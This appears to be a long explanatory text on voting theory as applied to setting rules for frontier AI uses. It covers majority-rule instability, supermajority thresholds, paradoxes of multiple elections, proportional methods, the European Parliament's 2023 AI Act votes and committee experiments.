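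Moving the starting point would not help, because the core is empty, meaning that no policy is safe from defeat by a majority. The three blocs' ideal points form a triangle. If a policy does not lie on the side joining two blocs' ideal points, the nearest point on that side is closer to both, so those blocs can vote together for it. An unbeatable policy would have to lie on all three sides of the triangle, which is impossible.

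### Plott's symmetry condition

In 1967 the American economist Charles Plott worked out when a policy with several dimensions can survive every majority vote against it. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) restates his result. It assumes a finite number of voters with smooth preferences, at most one of whom considers the policy ideal. Under these assumptions, no small change can win a majority if and only if all the voters who would prefer a different policy can be paired so that the two in each pair want to move it in exactly opposite directions.

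When voters judge by distance, the two members of each pair must lie on a straight line through the policy, on opposite sides of it. Suppose five voters have ideal points at (5,5), (2,5), (9,5), (5,1) and (5,8). The policy (5,5) is stable because any change that pleases the voter at (2,5) displeases the one at (9,5), the same holds for the other pair, and the voter at (5,5) opposes every change. The members of a pair can be at different distances from the policy, since only their directions matter. But if the voter at (5,8) shifts to (5.1,8), that voter and the one at (5,1) no longer lie on a line through (5,5), and a majority prefers some other policy.

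A larger electorate doesn't make the exact condition easier to meet. McKelvey and colleagues extended it to a continuous spread of voters. For a policy to be an equilibrium, the share of voters who want to move it in any given cone of directions must equal the share who want to move it in the opposite cone. They conclude that such an equilibrium would be rare in this case too.

They also point out an exception that matters for bloc voting. If two of five voters have their ideal points exactly at the policy and the other three surround it, the policy is stable without any pairing. All three outer voters would have to support a change, and no change suits all three. A trade union or a company that casts many identical votes could therefore keep a policy stable when the same number of independent voters would not.

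### What McKelvey and Schofield proved

Plott's condition does not establish how far majority votes can move policy when the condition fails. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) proved that if the core is empty and voters judge policies by distance from their ideal policy, a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other. Norman Schofield proved a related result in 1978 for other kinds of smooth preferences.

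With three blocs whose ideal points form a triangle, a series of majority votes can move the current policy to any target policy if the scales have no ends. Reflecting the current policy across the line through two blocs' ideal points gives a point exactly as far from both blocs as the policy itself. A proposal just short of that point is slightly closer to both, so they approve it. Repeating this with each side of the triangle in turn gradually moves the policy outwards, as far as needed. Once it is further from every bloc than the target is, all three blocs will vote for the target.

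*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) shows that a series of majority votes can lead from almost any policy to almost any other, even if voters don't judge policies by distance, as long as their preferences are continuous and no two voters' preferences coincide locally. McKelvey adds that someone who designs the agenda can generally steer pairwise votes to virtually any policy, even when every voter prefers the same alternative to it.

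These theorems prove that a path exists, but not that voters will follow it. For that to happen, somebody must know the voters' preferences well enough to find the path, have the power to propose each step, and be able to stop at the right moment. The voters must also compare each proposal only with the policy in force, without considering what might be proposed later.

Voters who look ahead can break the chain. Suppose the three blocs know that (5,0), (2,4), (9,5) and (0,10) will come up in that order, that the winner of each vote faces the next proposal, and that the last vote is final. The open bloc sees that (9,5) would lose to (0,10), the policy it likes least, so it votes to keep (2,4), even though (9,5) is much nearer to its ideal. In the last vote, the narrow and open blocs keep (2,4) against (0,10). Foresight changes the final policy from (0,10) to (2,4) with the same agenda and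 preferences.

There is also a limit to how far a single vote can move policy. Feld, Grofman and Miller derive limits on agenda control from the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. A median line is any line with no more than half of the voters strictly on either side. In the example, the yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle, with centre (5, 2.94) and radius 2.94.

A winning proposal can lie at most two yolk radii further from the yolk's centre than the policy it replaces. To win, the proposal needs a majority on its side of the line midway between the two policies, so some median line parallel to the midway line must either coincide with it or lie on the proposal's side. The yolk touches that median line, so its centre can be at most one radius from the midway line on the old policy's side. This limits the extra distance to two radii, which is 5.88 per vote in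 the example.

If the vetting bloc's ideal point moves to (5,0.1), the three blocs lie almost on a straight line. The core is still empty, but the radius shrinks to about 0.05. Moving the policy ten units from the centre would then take at least a hundred votes, each on a carefully chosen proposal. An electorate that only just fails Plott's test may therefore be stable enough in practice. Feld and colleagues find that agendas can move policy towards the centre much more easily than away from it, and they expect plausible agendas to end in the central area.

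### The uncovered set

Another way to narrow the likely outcomes is to discard every policy that another policy covers. Policy A covers policy B if A beats B and also beats every policy that B beats. The remaining policies form the uncovered set, which the political scientist Nicholas Miller introduced in 1980.

Suppose the five policies from (5,3) to (0,10) in the table are the only options. The policy (0,10) beats only (9,5), and (5,0) beats them both, so (5,0) covers (0,10). The policy (5,0) also covers the starting point, which leaves (5,0), (2,4) and (9,5) as the uncovered set. The method therefore excludes the extreme outcome, (0,10), but cannot pick a winner from the remaining three because they form a cycle. The voters who looked ahead also ended up in this set.

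If proposals can lie anywhere on the two scales, a policy is always covered when every voter prefers the same alternative to it. For example, every bloc prefers (4.2,7.6) to (0,10), so any majority that prefers (0,10) to a third policy also prefers (4.2,7.6) to that policy.

### A core that voters may never reach

Even when a stable policy exists, majority voting may not lead to it. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle, 1980) gives an example with four voters and five options. Four of the options form a cycle, each beating the next by three votes to one. Every voter ranks the fifth option third, and it ties two to two with each of the others. No majority would vote to leave it, so it is the only option in the core, but no majority would vote to adopt it either. The group ends up with it only if it was the status quo at the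 start.

Majority rule has better prospects of settling on a policy when policies lie on continuous scales. *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* (Bhattacharya and Ciardiello, 2026) studies even numbers of voters who prefer policies closer to their own ideal, where a single stable policy, the core, lies inside the range of possible policies. The core does not beat every other policy directly, but it can be reached through an intermediate one. For example, with four voters whose ideals are (0,5), (10,5), (5,0) and (5,10), the core is (5,5), which only ties with (5.5,5.5). Three voters prefer (5,5.5) to (5.5,5.5), and three prefer (5,5) to (5,5.5), so two votes are enough to move from (5.5,5.5) to the core.

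Bhattacharya and Ciardiello prove that a finite chain of this kind leads to the core from every starting point. Like McKelvey's, their theorem assumes honest voting and shows only that a path exists. Here, though, no majority will vote to leave the core once voters reach it.

Fiorina and Shepsle are not very worried by the chaos theorems as a whole. Political outcomes can follow regular patterns without a mathematical equilibrium, because they also depend on the institutions in which people vote. By the same reasoning, a policy in equilibrium is not guaranteed to last. People who lose under it can introduce new options, raise a new issue, change the voting rules or take the decision to another body.

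### Requiring more than a majority

Requiring a supermajority, meaning a set share of votes above one half, can stop the wandering. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, found how high that share must be. The result assumes that voters have continuous and convex preferences, which roughly means that they like a compromise at least as much as the worse of the two policies it lies between. If policies vary in d dimensions, a core exists for every such electorate if and only if the required share exceeds d/(d+1). The share must therefore be more than one half in one dimension, two thirds in two and three quarters in three.

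The three blocs show why two dimensions need a threshold of more than two thirds. Any two of the blocs can agree on a change, and together they make up exactly two thirds of the voters. In three dimensions, with four equal blocs at the corners of a pyramid, three of the blocs, or three quarters of the voters, can always agree on a change. If the organisers in the example required "at least two thirds", every step in the table would still pass, but if they required "more than two thirds", none of the four steps to (0,10) would. For a ballot with a fixed list of T options, Greenberg's condition is a share above (T−1)/T, so a vote on six versions of a rule would need more than five sixths.

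These thresholds are high because they must work for every possible electorate. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, showed that a lower threshold suffices if voters' attitudes are similar enough. They restrict both the form of individual preferences and their distribution across voters. Roughly, the voters' ideal points must form a single cluster. With d policy dimensions, the required share is then 1 − (d/(d+1))^d, which never exceeds about 64 per cent.

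| Dimensions | Threshold for any electorate (Greenberg) | Threshold for a suitably spread electorate (Caplin and Nalebuff) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 57.8% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 59.8% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 61.4% |

Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, show that the mean voter's favourite policy is safe under a 64 per cent rule. If the voters in the earlier triangle were spread evenly over its area instead of grouped in three blocs at its corners, their average ideal point would be (5,3), where the example began. Any straight line through (5,3) leaves at least four ninths of the triangle on each side. The supporters of a rival policy all lie on the rival's side of a line that passes between it and (5,3), so they make up less than five ninths (55.6 per cent) of the voters. Only about 31 per cent would support the change to (5,0)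 that two thirds approved in the example.

A 64 per cent rule would not have stopped the three blocs from changing the policy, because each change had 66.7 per cent support. The blocs violate the condition on the spread of voters, since every voter is at one of three corners and nobody is in between. A 64 per cent rule is therefore not guaranteed to settle on a policy when the electorate consists of organised camps, such as developers, civil society groups and governments that each vote as a bloc.

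Both supermajority rules favour the status quo. If a change needs more than two thirds of the vote, all three blocs must agree, and no policy inside the triangle or on its edges can be replaced. If the policy in force is (0,0), the narrow bloc keeps its ideal permanently, while the other two are left with a policy at least 10 units from their own ideals. Because the core is so large, the outcome depends more on the starting policy than on the voters' preferences.

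A supermajority rule that applies to every policy change protects the existing policy. New uses of frontier AI are usually permitted by default, so a two-thirds requirement would let just over a third of voters keep a use legal. Once a ban passed, the same share could block its repeal.

Organisers also have to specify which group the required share is measured against. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, distinguishes a simple majority of those who express a preference from an absolute majority of all voters, and notes that one version of the absolute rule keeps the status quo when neither side reaches half. Under that version, if 60 of 100 eligible people vote, a change needs the support of 51, or 85 per cent of those voting, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against the change.

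### Voting on one dimension at a time

Organisers can also limit what a single proposal may change. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle responded to McKelvey's theorem by letting voters decide one dimension at a time, according to study notes on his 1979 paper *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*. Each vote is then on a single scale, where the median voter theorem applies.

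In the example, the blocs' favourite values for breadth are 0, 5 and 10, so the median is 5. Their favourite values for strictness are 0, 0 and 9, so the median is 0. Voting stops at (5,0). The narrow bloc would like fewer uses and the open bloc more, but neither can win a majority for its change, and a majority opposes any checks. Two blocs would still prefer (2,4) to (5,0), but the chair would rule that proposal out of order because it changes both dimensions at once. Political scientists call this kind of result a structure-induced equilibrium, because the procedure makes it stable.

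Whoever divides the question into dimensions gains a good deal of power. Suppose the organisers put two different questions. The first asks how far to widen the range of uses while tightening the checks by the same amount, which moves the policy along x + y. The second asks how far to widen the range while loosening the checks by the same amount, which moves it along x − y. The blocs' favourite values for x + y are 0, 10 and 14, with a median of 10. Their favourite values for x − y are 0, 10 and −4, with a median of 0. The policy with those two medians is (5,5). Although nobody's preferences have changed, the vetting bloc is now 4 units from its ideal instead of 9, and the other two blocs are each 7.07 units from theirs instead of 5.

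The order of the questions makes no difference here because the blocs have separable preferences, meaning that what a voter wants on one question does not depend on how the others are decided. Many people's views on user checks would probably depend on what the model is allowed to do. Someone might see no need for checks if it may only draft letters, but insist on them if it may search for security flaws. Such voters have to guess the result of one question while voting on the other, or vote on them in turn and accept that the first result will influence the second.

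### Riker, Miller and Mackie on what a majority decision means

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), William Riker used results like these to argue, in his critic Gerry Mackie's summary, that the outcomes of democratic voting are arbitrary and meaningless. If majorities cycle, the policy that emerges depends on the order of the votes, and nobody can call it the will of the people. Riker and Barry Weingast applied the argument to legislatures, according to Law & Liberty's *Does "Social Choice" Theory Support Heightened Judicial Review?* They argued that whoever orders the votes effectively chooses the outcome, so courts should examine legislation more strictly.

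The example gives Riker some support. Majorities voting honestly led three blocs to (0,10), and a chair from the vetting bloc could have led them to that bloc's preferred corner of the triangle. Someone who knew only the final policy would learn more about the chair than about the voters. But Riker's criticism applies to legislatures as much as to referendums, so it gives no reason to prefer a parliamentary vote on AI rules to a public one. Dowding notes in *Can Populism Be Defended?* that critics have aimed it at both representative and direct democracy. The criticism also has much less force when voters disagree on a single scale, or when they know the agenda in advance and can anticipate later votes.

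Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, accepts that majorities shift and argues that this is good for democracy. Pluralists are political theorists who hold that democracies last when citizens belong to many overlapping groups. Miller observes that the preference patterns they think keep a democracy stable are essentially the same ones that, according to social choice theory, make its decisions unstable. If no majority is permanent, people who lose today can hope to find new allies, which gives them a reason to keep accepting the system.

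A short proof supports part of this. Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, defines a permanent loser as a voter on the losing side of every possible vote between two options. If such a voter existed, the majority's ranking would be the reverse of that voter's, and so would contain no cycle, since one person's ranking contains none. A cycle therefore rules out permanent losers. On a single scale, by contrast, if 55 of 100 voters want a total ban and like every step away from it less, they win every vote.

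Grofman and Uhlaner distinguish several kinds of stability, which helps to separate the two sides. Voters may accept an outcome as binding, or they may accept the rules for making decisions while trying to reverse the outcome. Miller's argument is about accepting those rules. It is less reassuring to providers, who bear the cost of each policy change.

Winning some votes also does little to protect a group. The narrow bloc was on the winning side three times out of four and still finished far from what it wanted. Losers can have a chance of winning even without a cycle. Miller himself gives an example in which three voters have different favourites but all rank the same compromise second. The compromise beats every other option, so there is no cycle, yet each voter still wins some of the possible votes. Where such a compromise exists, policy can be stable without anyone losing permanently.

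Riker illustrated his theory with episodes from American history, and argued that politicians brought about the Civil War by manipulating the dimensions of political conflict. Mackie's *Democracy Defended* disputes this evidence episode by episode, covering contested amendments in Congress, the Wilmot Proviso (an 1846 proposal to keep slavery out of territory taken from Mexico) and Abraham Lincoln's election in 1860. Mackie concludes that almost all the empirical claims are wrong, and that cycles, agenda control and strategic voting are not frequent, harmful or incurable enough to undermine democracy.

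If Mackie is right about the history, Riker loses his best evidence that the theoretical danger is common in practice, but the theorems still stand. *Public Choice Defended*, a critical review of Mackie's book, replies that public choice theorists generally use "incoherence" in a narrower sense, to mean that several outcomes could each win a majority and voting does not settle on one of them.

On that reading, a majority decision still rules out many policies, including most of those a dictator might impose, but it does not identify one policy as the people's choice.

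A defender of Riker can add that manipulation does not require an existing cycle. Suppose the three blocs have only ever discussed the breadth of permitted uses, and nobody has considered checks on users. The median voter theorem holds, and the policy settles at (5,0). A politician who loses under that policy then raises the issue of checks and proposes (2,4), which wins by two blocs to one. The Majority for (5,0) was real, but it lasted only until someone raised the second issue. New AI capabilities regularly raise issues that earlier voters had no reason to consider.

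Ingham (2013) thinks Mackie greatly overstates the case against Riker's premise, but he reaches the opposite conclusion to Riker. He thinks the paradoxes are much more troubling for theories that give ordinary citizens a limited role, as Riker's does, than for direct democracy, where citizens decide policy themselves. The example supports him only if citizens can put their own proposals on the ballot. The narrow and open blocs can then restore (5,3) as soon as a chair has led them away from it. If a company or a government alone decides what goes to the vote, the blocs have to accept (4.2,7.6).

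## Voting on a whole list of permitted uses

A usage policy, or a law such as the AI Act, covers many use categories. The simplest way to vote on such a list is to ask a yes-or-no question about each category and follow the majority on each. May's theorem is a good argument for majority rule on any one of these questions, but the answers together may form a list that few voters want.

### A winning list that nobody chose

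Suppose voters decide whether employers may use frontier AI for three purposes: reading staff emails, tracking where staff go and rating their performance. Three groups of equal size each want to permit two of these uses and ban one.

| Voters | Reading emails | Tracking movements | Rating performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second group | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third group | No | Yes | Yes |
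| Result | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each use passes by two to one, so employers may do all of them, although nobody voted for all three. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) describes several versions of this result.

In the example, four other lists also have no votes, but with 13 voters the winning list can be the only one that nobody chose. Let Y stand for permitting a use and N for banning it. If three voters choose YYN, three choose YNY, three choose NYY, and one voter chooses each of YNN, NYN, NNY and NNN, then every use passes by 7 to 6 and the winning list is YYY.

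The winning list can even be the exact opposite of the most popular one. Suppose 11 voters mark yes (Y) or no (N) for each of four uses. Two voters each choose YYYN, YYNY, YNYY and NYYY, and three choose NNNN. All four uses pass by 6 to 5, although the most common ballot was for a complete ban.

Scarsini (1998) proved in *A strong paradox of multiple elections* that the lists most similar to the winner may also have no votes. For example, there are ten ways to permit exactly three of five uses. If ten voters each choose a different one, every use passes by 6 to 4, and all five are permitted although every voter wanted to ban two.

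Brams and colleagues found the paradox in the ballots of 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County, who decided 28 propositions in 1990. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because 28 yes-or-no questions allow about 268 million different lists, so nearly all of them were bound to get no votes. A case with only two questions is stronger evidence. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both a budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, though only 18 per cent of members voted for both.

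A list that matches no voter's ballot isn't necessarily a bad result. One way to score a list is to compare it with every ballot, adding a point for each answer that matches and subtracting a point for each that differs. Brams and colleagues prove that separate majority votes always produce the list with the highest total. In the employer example, YYY scores 3 points, because each group agrees with two of its answers and disagrees with one. YYN scores only 1, because it matches all three of the first group's answers but only one answer from each of the other groups. This is a reasonable defence of separate votes if all the questions matter equally and voters judge each one by itself.

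### When most voters lose most questions

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in 1976 that a high average can still leave most voters dissatisfied. Suppose five voters decide on the same three uses and cast the ballots YNN, NYN, NNY, YYY and YYY. Each use passes by 3 to 2. The last two voters get everything they wanted, but the other three, a majority, each lose on two of the three questions.

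If each voter prefers the list that matches more of their own answers, those three would rather ban everything than permit everything, so NNN beats YYY by 3 to 2. But NNN loses to YNN, which loses to YYN, which loses to YYY, because each step permits one more use that three of the five voters want permitted. Majority preferences among whole lists therefore form a cycle. A party that promised to ban all three uses would defeat one that promised to permit them, even though a majority disagreed with the winning party on each use. Political scientists call this version Ostrogorski's paradox.

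Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the winning side averages at least three quarters of the vote across the questions, as the mathematician Carl Wagner showed in 1983. The paradox requires more than half the voters to each lose more than half the questions, so more than a quarter of all the individual votes must be on the losing side. In the example, 6 of the 15 votes, or 40 per cent, are on the losing side.

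### When one answer depends on another

The result in the employer example is worse if the uses interact. Suppose all three groups can live with any two kinds of monitoring but dread all three together, because an employer who reads emails, tracks movements and rates performance knows almost everything about its staff. The groups cast the same ballots as before and all three uses pass, but YYY is now every voter's last choice. The political scientists Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou showed in 2000 that separate votes can produce an outcome every voter ranks last when preferences are not separable. Counting how many of each voter's answers match the result no longer helps to defend it, because these voters care about the combination.

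Voters who try to guess the other results can also end up with a rule they dislike. Every group wants to permit two of the three uses, so anyone who expects two to pass has reason to vote against the third, whichever it is. If everybody reasons this way about every question, all three uses fail.

Voting on the uses one after another avoids the worst outcome, because everybody votes against the third use once two have passed. But the order of the votes influences which use stays banned.

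### Packages and traded votes

Organisers can also put complete lists on the ballot, so that voters can reject a bad combination directly. Brams and colleagues consider letting people approve several lists or rank them under the Borda count. The number of possible lists doubles with each added use, from eight for three uses to 1,024 for ten. With that many, somebody would have to choose a few for the ballot, and that person would control the agenda.

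A package can also satisfy strong preferences that would lose in separate votes. Suppose hospitals, security firms and film studios have equal weight in a stakeholder vote, and each wants a different use permitted. Permitting a use benefits the group that wants it by 5 points and harms each of the other two by 1 point. In separate votes, every use fails by two to one. A package of all three leaves each group 3 points better off (5 − 1 − 1), so it passes unanimously. The groups can get the same result in separate votes if they promise to vote for one another's uses.

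Such deals are fragile. Once the package is in force, the hospitals and the security firms would each gain a point by voting to withdraw the studios' permission. If preferences are separable, any package that beats the result of separate votes has the same weakness. It must go against the majority on at least one question, so a proposal to change that one answer would pass. Such a package lasts only if its supporters keep their word or a rule prevents them from reopening it.

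Trading votes can also hurt people outside the deal. If each permission takes 3 points from each of the other groups instead of 1, two groups still gain 2 points each by trading, but the third loses 6. Suppose there are six uses, and each pair of groups trades votes on a different two. Every group gains 4 points from its own two deals and loses 6 from the deal between the other two groups, so all three end up 2 points worse off. William Riker and Steven Brams described this paradox of vote trading in 1973.

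### Agreeing on the reasons and rejecting the conclusion

People could vote on general principles and apply them to each use, instead of voting on every use separately. The AI Act follows this structure by defining which systems are high-risk and setting duties for all of them. Suppose three groups of equal size answer two questions of principle and one question about a particular use.

| Voters | Is this use high-risk? | Should high-risk uses need a licence? | Should this use need a licence? |
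|---|---|---|---|
| First group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second group | Yes | No | No |
| Third group | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group's views are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. This problem is called the discursive dilemma, and changing the voting method does not easily remove it. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting method can always give complete and consistent answers to logically connected questions like these while meeting three conditions. The method must accept every consistent set of individual views, give all voters equal weight, and decide every question by the same formula, using only the votes on that question.

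Organisers can avoid the contradiction by asking only about the principles or only about the licence. If they ask only about the principles, the use will need a licence even though two thirds of the voters think it should not need one. If they ask only about the licence, the proposal fails, but providers don't learn how to treat the next use of the same kind. Voting on principles also gives people a reason to misstate their views. For example, the second group could prevent the licence by voting that the use is not high-risk, even though it believes the use is high-risk.

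The European Commission's two conditions for reopening the list of banned practices could produce the same conflict in a vote. One majority might find that a practice undermines fundamental rights, and a different majority might find that existing law leaves a gap. The ban could still fail because too few people believe both.

### Uses that concern only the user

Some uses of a model affect hardly anyone except the user, and it is debatable whether other people should vote on them. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that leaving such choices to individuals can conflict even with unanimous preferences.

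Suppose a setting lets a model write sexually explicit stories for an adult user. Ann disapproves of such stories and would like nobody to read them, but she would rather read them herself than have Ben read them, because she thinks they would do him more harm. Ben enjoys them, but he would be more pleased if Ann read them and became less prudish. The three outcomes to compare are that only Ann has the setting on, only Ben does, or neither does.

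- Ann ranks them: neither, only Ann, only Ben.
- Ben ranks them: only Ann, only Ben, neither.

If Ann decides what she reads, "neither" must rank above "only Ann", and if Ben decides what he reads, "only Ben" must rank above "neither". But both prefer "only Ann" to "only Ben". These three judgements form a cycle, so every outcome ranks below another. Sen proved that no method that accepts every combination of preferences can respect unanimous preferences, give at least two people a private choice of this kind, and always avoid such cycles.

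The conflict arises because Ann and Ben care about what each other reads. One answer is to disregard those preferences and keep private uses off the ballot. Another is to let them make a bargain in which Ann switches the setting on and Ben leaves it off. But Ann would then have a reason to break the bargain, and enforcing it would mean monitoring her reading.

Keeping private uses off the ballot also requires someone to decide which uses are private. A story about invented characters may count as private, but a realistic image of a stranger does not, even if the user never shows it to anyone.

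### Giving each group a share of the list

Under separate majority votes, the same majority can win every question. Suppose a company lets its users choose five of ten compatible changes to its policy. Sixty of 100 voters approve the five changes that loosen rules, and the other 40 approve the five that tighten rules on other uses. If the five changes with the most approvals win, all five loosen the rules. Proportional methods, which electoral theorists designed for choosing committees, give smaller groups a share of the result.

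Under proportional approval voting, a voter gives a list 1 point for the first change on it that they approve, half a point for the second, a third for the third, and so on. The list with the highest total wins. A list of five loosening changes scores 137 points, because the 60 supporters give it about 2.28 points each and the others give it nothing. A list of three loosening and two tightening changes scores 170, the highest total, so the places are divided in proportion to the sizes of the two groups.

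The method of equal shares reaches the same result by giving each of the 100 voters a budget of 0.05 units and charging 1 unit for each of the five places. Supporters of a change split its cost as equally as their remaining money allows. At each step, the method picks the affordable change with the lowest maximum payment per supporter. The 60 voters each pay one sixtieth of a unit for a loosening change, so they can afford three. The 40 each pay one fortieth for a tightening change, so they can afford two. In other elections, voters may have money left when no group can afford another change, so the organisers need an extra rule for filling the last places.

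Both methods provide a guarantee called extended justified representation. Suppose a list has k places, and at least a share ℓ/k of the voters all approve the same ℓ proposals. Then at least one of those voters approves at least ℓ proposals on the final list. Here the 40 voters have a claim to two places out of five. The guarantee is weaker for a group whose members agree on only some proposals, because it ensures this result for only one of them.

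Berker, Tewolde and colleagues study a stronger guarantee, called core stability, in *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (2025). It resembles the core of majority rule, except that a group smaller than a majority can also object. A group has a valid objection if it can name a list that takes up no more than the group's proportional share of the places, and every member approves of more proposals on that list than on the chosen one. The list of five loosening changes is not core stable, because the 40 voters could name any two tightening changes.

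Nobody knows whether a list that passes this test always exists, and every known method sometimes picks a list that fails it. Berker and colleagues report a proof by Dominik Peters that proportional approval voting always picks a list that passes when there are up to eight places to fill, and a counterexample with nine. This guarantee covers a short list of policy changes, but not a policy with dozens of rules.

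The guarantees do not automatically carry over to a yes-or-no list, because a use cannot be both permitted and banned, and two groups may each have a fair claim to decide the same question. Suppose 60 of 100 voters want to ban five uses and the other 40 want to permit all five. A proportional result would ban three and permit two. That may be fair if the uses matter mainly to the people who want them, but it is much harder to defend if the 60 believe that each use endangers everybody. The ballots also do not show which two uses to permit.

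### The European Parliament's vote of 14 June 2023

The European Parliament used both separate votes and a package to settle its negotiating position on the AI Act. Two committees had prepared a compromise that members of all seven political groups supported, according to EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023). The compromise completely banned live biometric identification in public places. In return, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) had obtained a concession that police could identify people from recordings if a court authorised it, the news service Agence Europe reported.

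Before the full Parliament voted, the EPP reopened the question by proposing to let police use live identification to search for missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and find suspects under a European arrest warrant. In *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*, Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso (2023) report that members upheld the complete ban by 335 votes to 235. Members also rejected, by 327 to 233, an explanatory passage in which the EPP argued that the benefits could outweigh the risks in extraordinary circumstances. Brando Benifei, a socialist and one of the two members in charge of the bill, criticised the EPP for going back on the deal.

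The Parliament held ten separate votes on parts of Article 5, as listed in HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023). One vote, on two identical amendments to ban automated surveillance of people's behaviour, failed by 306 to 277, with 38 abstentions, according to *Historic vote* (2023), a statement by Patrick Breyer, a member who supported the ban. EDRi reports that members voted separately on several of the biometric provisions, with majorities of 38 to 94. None of these accounts gives a separate tally for emotion recognition, predictive policing or the scraping of facial images.

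The published figures do not match exactly. The vote of 335 to 235 has a margin of 100, larger than any EDRi reports, and EDRi puts the margin on behavioural surveillance at 27 instead of 29. These differences are too small to affect who won.

Separate totals also give little information about how many members wanted the combined result, a ban on live identification but not on behavioural surveillance. If the same 621 members voted on both questions, anywhere from 20 to 306 of them could have supported both outcomes, given the reported totals.

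EDRi says Parliament adopted the committees' text word for word. The European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, gives the final vote as 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* reports Benifei as saying that a very large majority of the EPP supported the text. Many members who had lost the vote on live identification therefore still accepted the whole package.

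The Parliament then had to negotiate with the Council, which wanted wider exceptions for the police, and several bans became narrower. The table's description of the Parliament's position draws on EDRi and on *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023).

| Use | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Law of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Live biometric identification in public | Complete ban | Ban for law enforcement only, with exceptions for missing people and victims, serious threats, and suspects in serious cases |
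| Identification from recordings | Ban, except for police with a court's authorisation | Not on the list of bans |
| Emotion recognition | Ban for police, border authorities, employers and education | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Predictive policing | Ban | Ban if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Sorting people by biometric data | Ban for sensitive characteristics, including gender and citizenship status | Ban for inferring race, politics, union membership, religion or sexuality |
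| Untargeted scraping of facial images | Ban | Ban |

The law therefore contains the three kinds of exception that the EPP failed to secure in June 2023. In March 2024 the Parliament approved the negotiated agreement as a whole by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Of the EPP members who voted, 97 per cent were in favour, while 72 per cent of those from The Left were against. The larger majority does not show that members had changed their minds about police exceptions, because anyone who still wanted a complete ban on live identification had to decide whether it was worth voting against the rest of the law.

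## How often majorities cycle in experiments and recorded ballots

The instability theorems show that a majority could keep replacing one policy with another, but not how often real groups do so. Researchers have studied this in two main ways. Some pay small committees to choose a policy by majority vote. Members can propose almost anything, but their preferences are artificial. Others search the ballots of past elections for cycles. Those ballots come from real voters but cover only a few fixed options.

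### Committees with and without a core

The organisers of an experiment can set each voter's preferences, which nobody can know for certain in a parliament. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, Fiorina and Plott (1978) had five-person committees choose a point in a two-dimensional policy space. Each member had an ideal point and earned more money the closer the committee's choice came to it. Members could discuss which proposals they preferred but could not reveal how much money they would earn, which made private deals harder to arrange.

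Voting began from a policy that suited nobody, at the edge of the space. The experimenter called on a member, who could propose another point. If a majority preferred that point, it became the new policy. Members could also propose to stop. Once a majority agreed, the current policy became the committee's decision and determined everyone's pay.

In one series, the ideal points met Plott's symmetry condition, so the core was one member's ideal point. In another, the experimenters shifted that member's point slightly, which left the core empty and almost everything else unchanged. The committees' choices clustered closely around the core when there was one. The choices of the 15 committees without a core were only slightly more spread out and still fell mostly in the central area. Fiorina and Plott compared the results with 16 theories. The core predicted best where it existed, but no theory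 explained the results well when there was no core.

Outcomes still depended on the procedure. Other researchers had ended their experiments as soon as one proposal beat five alternatives. Fiorina and Plott calculated that this rule would have changed 17 of the 40 outcomes in their first series if members had behaved the same way. Committees also behaved quite differently when the stakes were much lower. An online poll where users have little at stake may therefore be a poor guide to how they would vote on a rule that affected their work.

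*Experiments on the Core* (1981) reports more committees whose choices did not depend only on whether there was a core (an option that no majority would replace with another). A committee may therefore not choose the core even when one exists, and it won't necessarily keep switching between options without one.

### Testing the uncovered set

The uncovered set was a possible explanation for the central clustering. A policy is in this set if it can beat every other policy either directly or in two steps, by beating a third policy that beats the other one. For years, researchers could calculate the set only in simple cases. William Bianco and his co-authors solved this by placing a grid over the policy space and having a computer compare the points.

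In *The uncovered set and its applications*, Bianco, Kam and colleagues (2017) report that 12 of Fiorina and Plott's 15 committees without a core chose a policy inside the uncovered set, and another chose one very close to it. None of the 16 original theories had fit the results as well.

The group also ran 103 sessions of its own, described in *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule* (Bianco, Lynch and colleagues, 2008). Some committees had five members, who could send one another unlimited anonymous messages by computer. Others had 35 members, who voted on paper and could communicate little or not at all. The experimenters used two arrangements of ideal points for each committee size.

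| Committees | Outcomes inside the uncovered set | Inside or within one grid unit |
|---|---|---|
| Five members, first arrangement | 28 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| Five members, second arrangement | 17 of 28 | 21 of 28 |
| 35 members, first arrangement | 10 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| 35 members, second arrangement | 10 of 22 | 13 of 22 |

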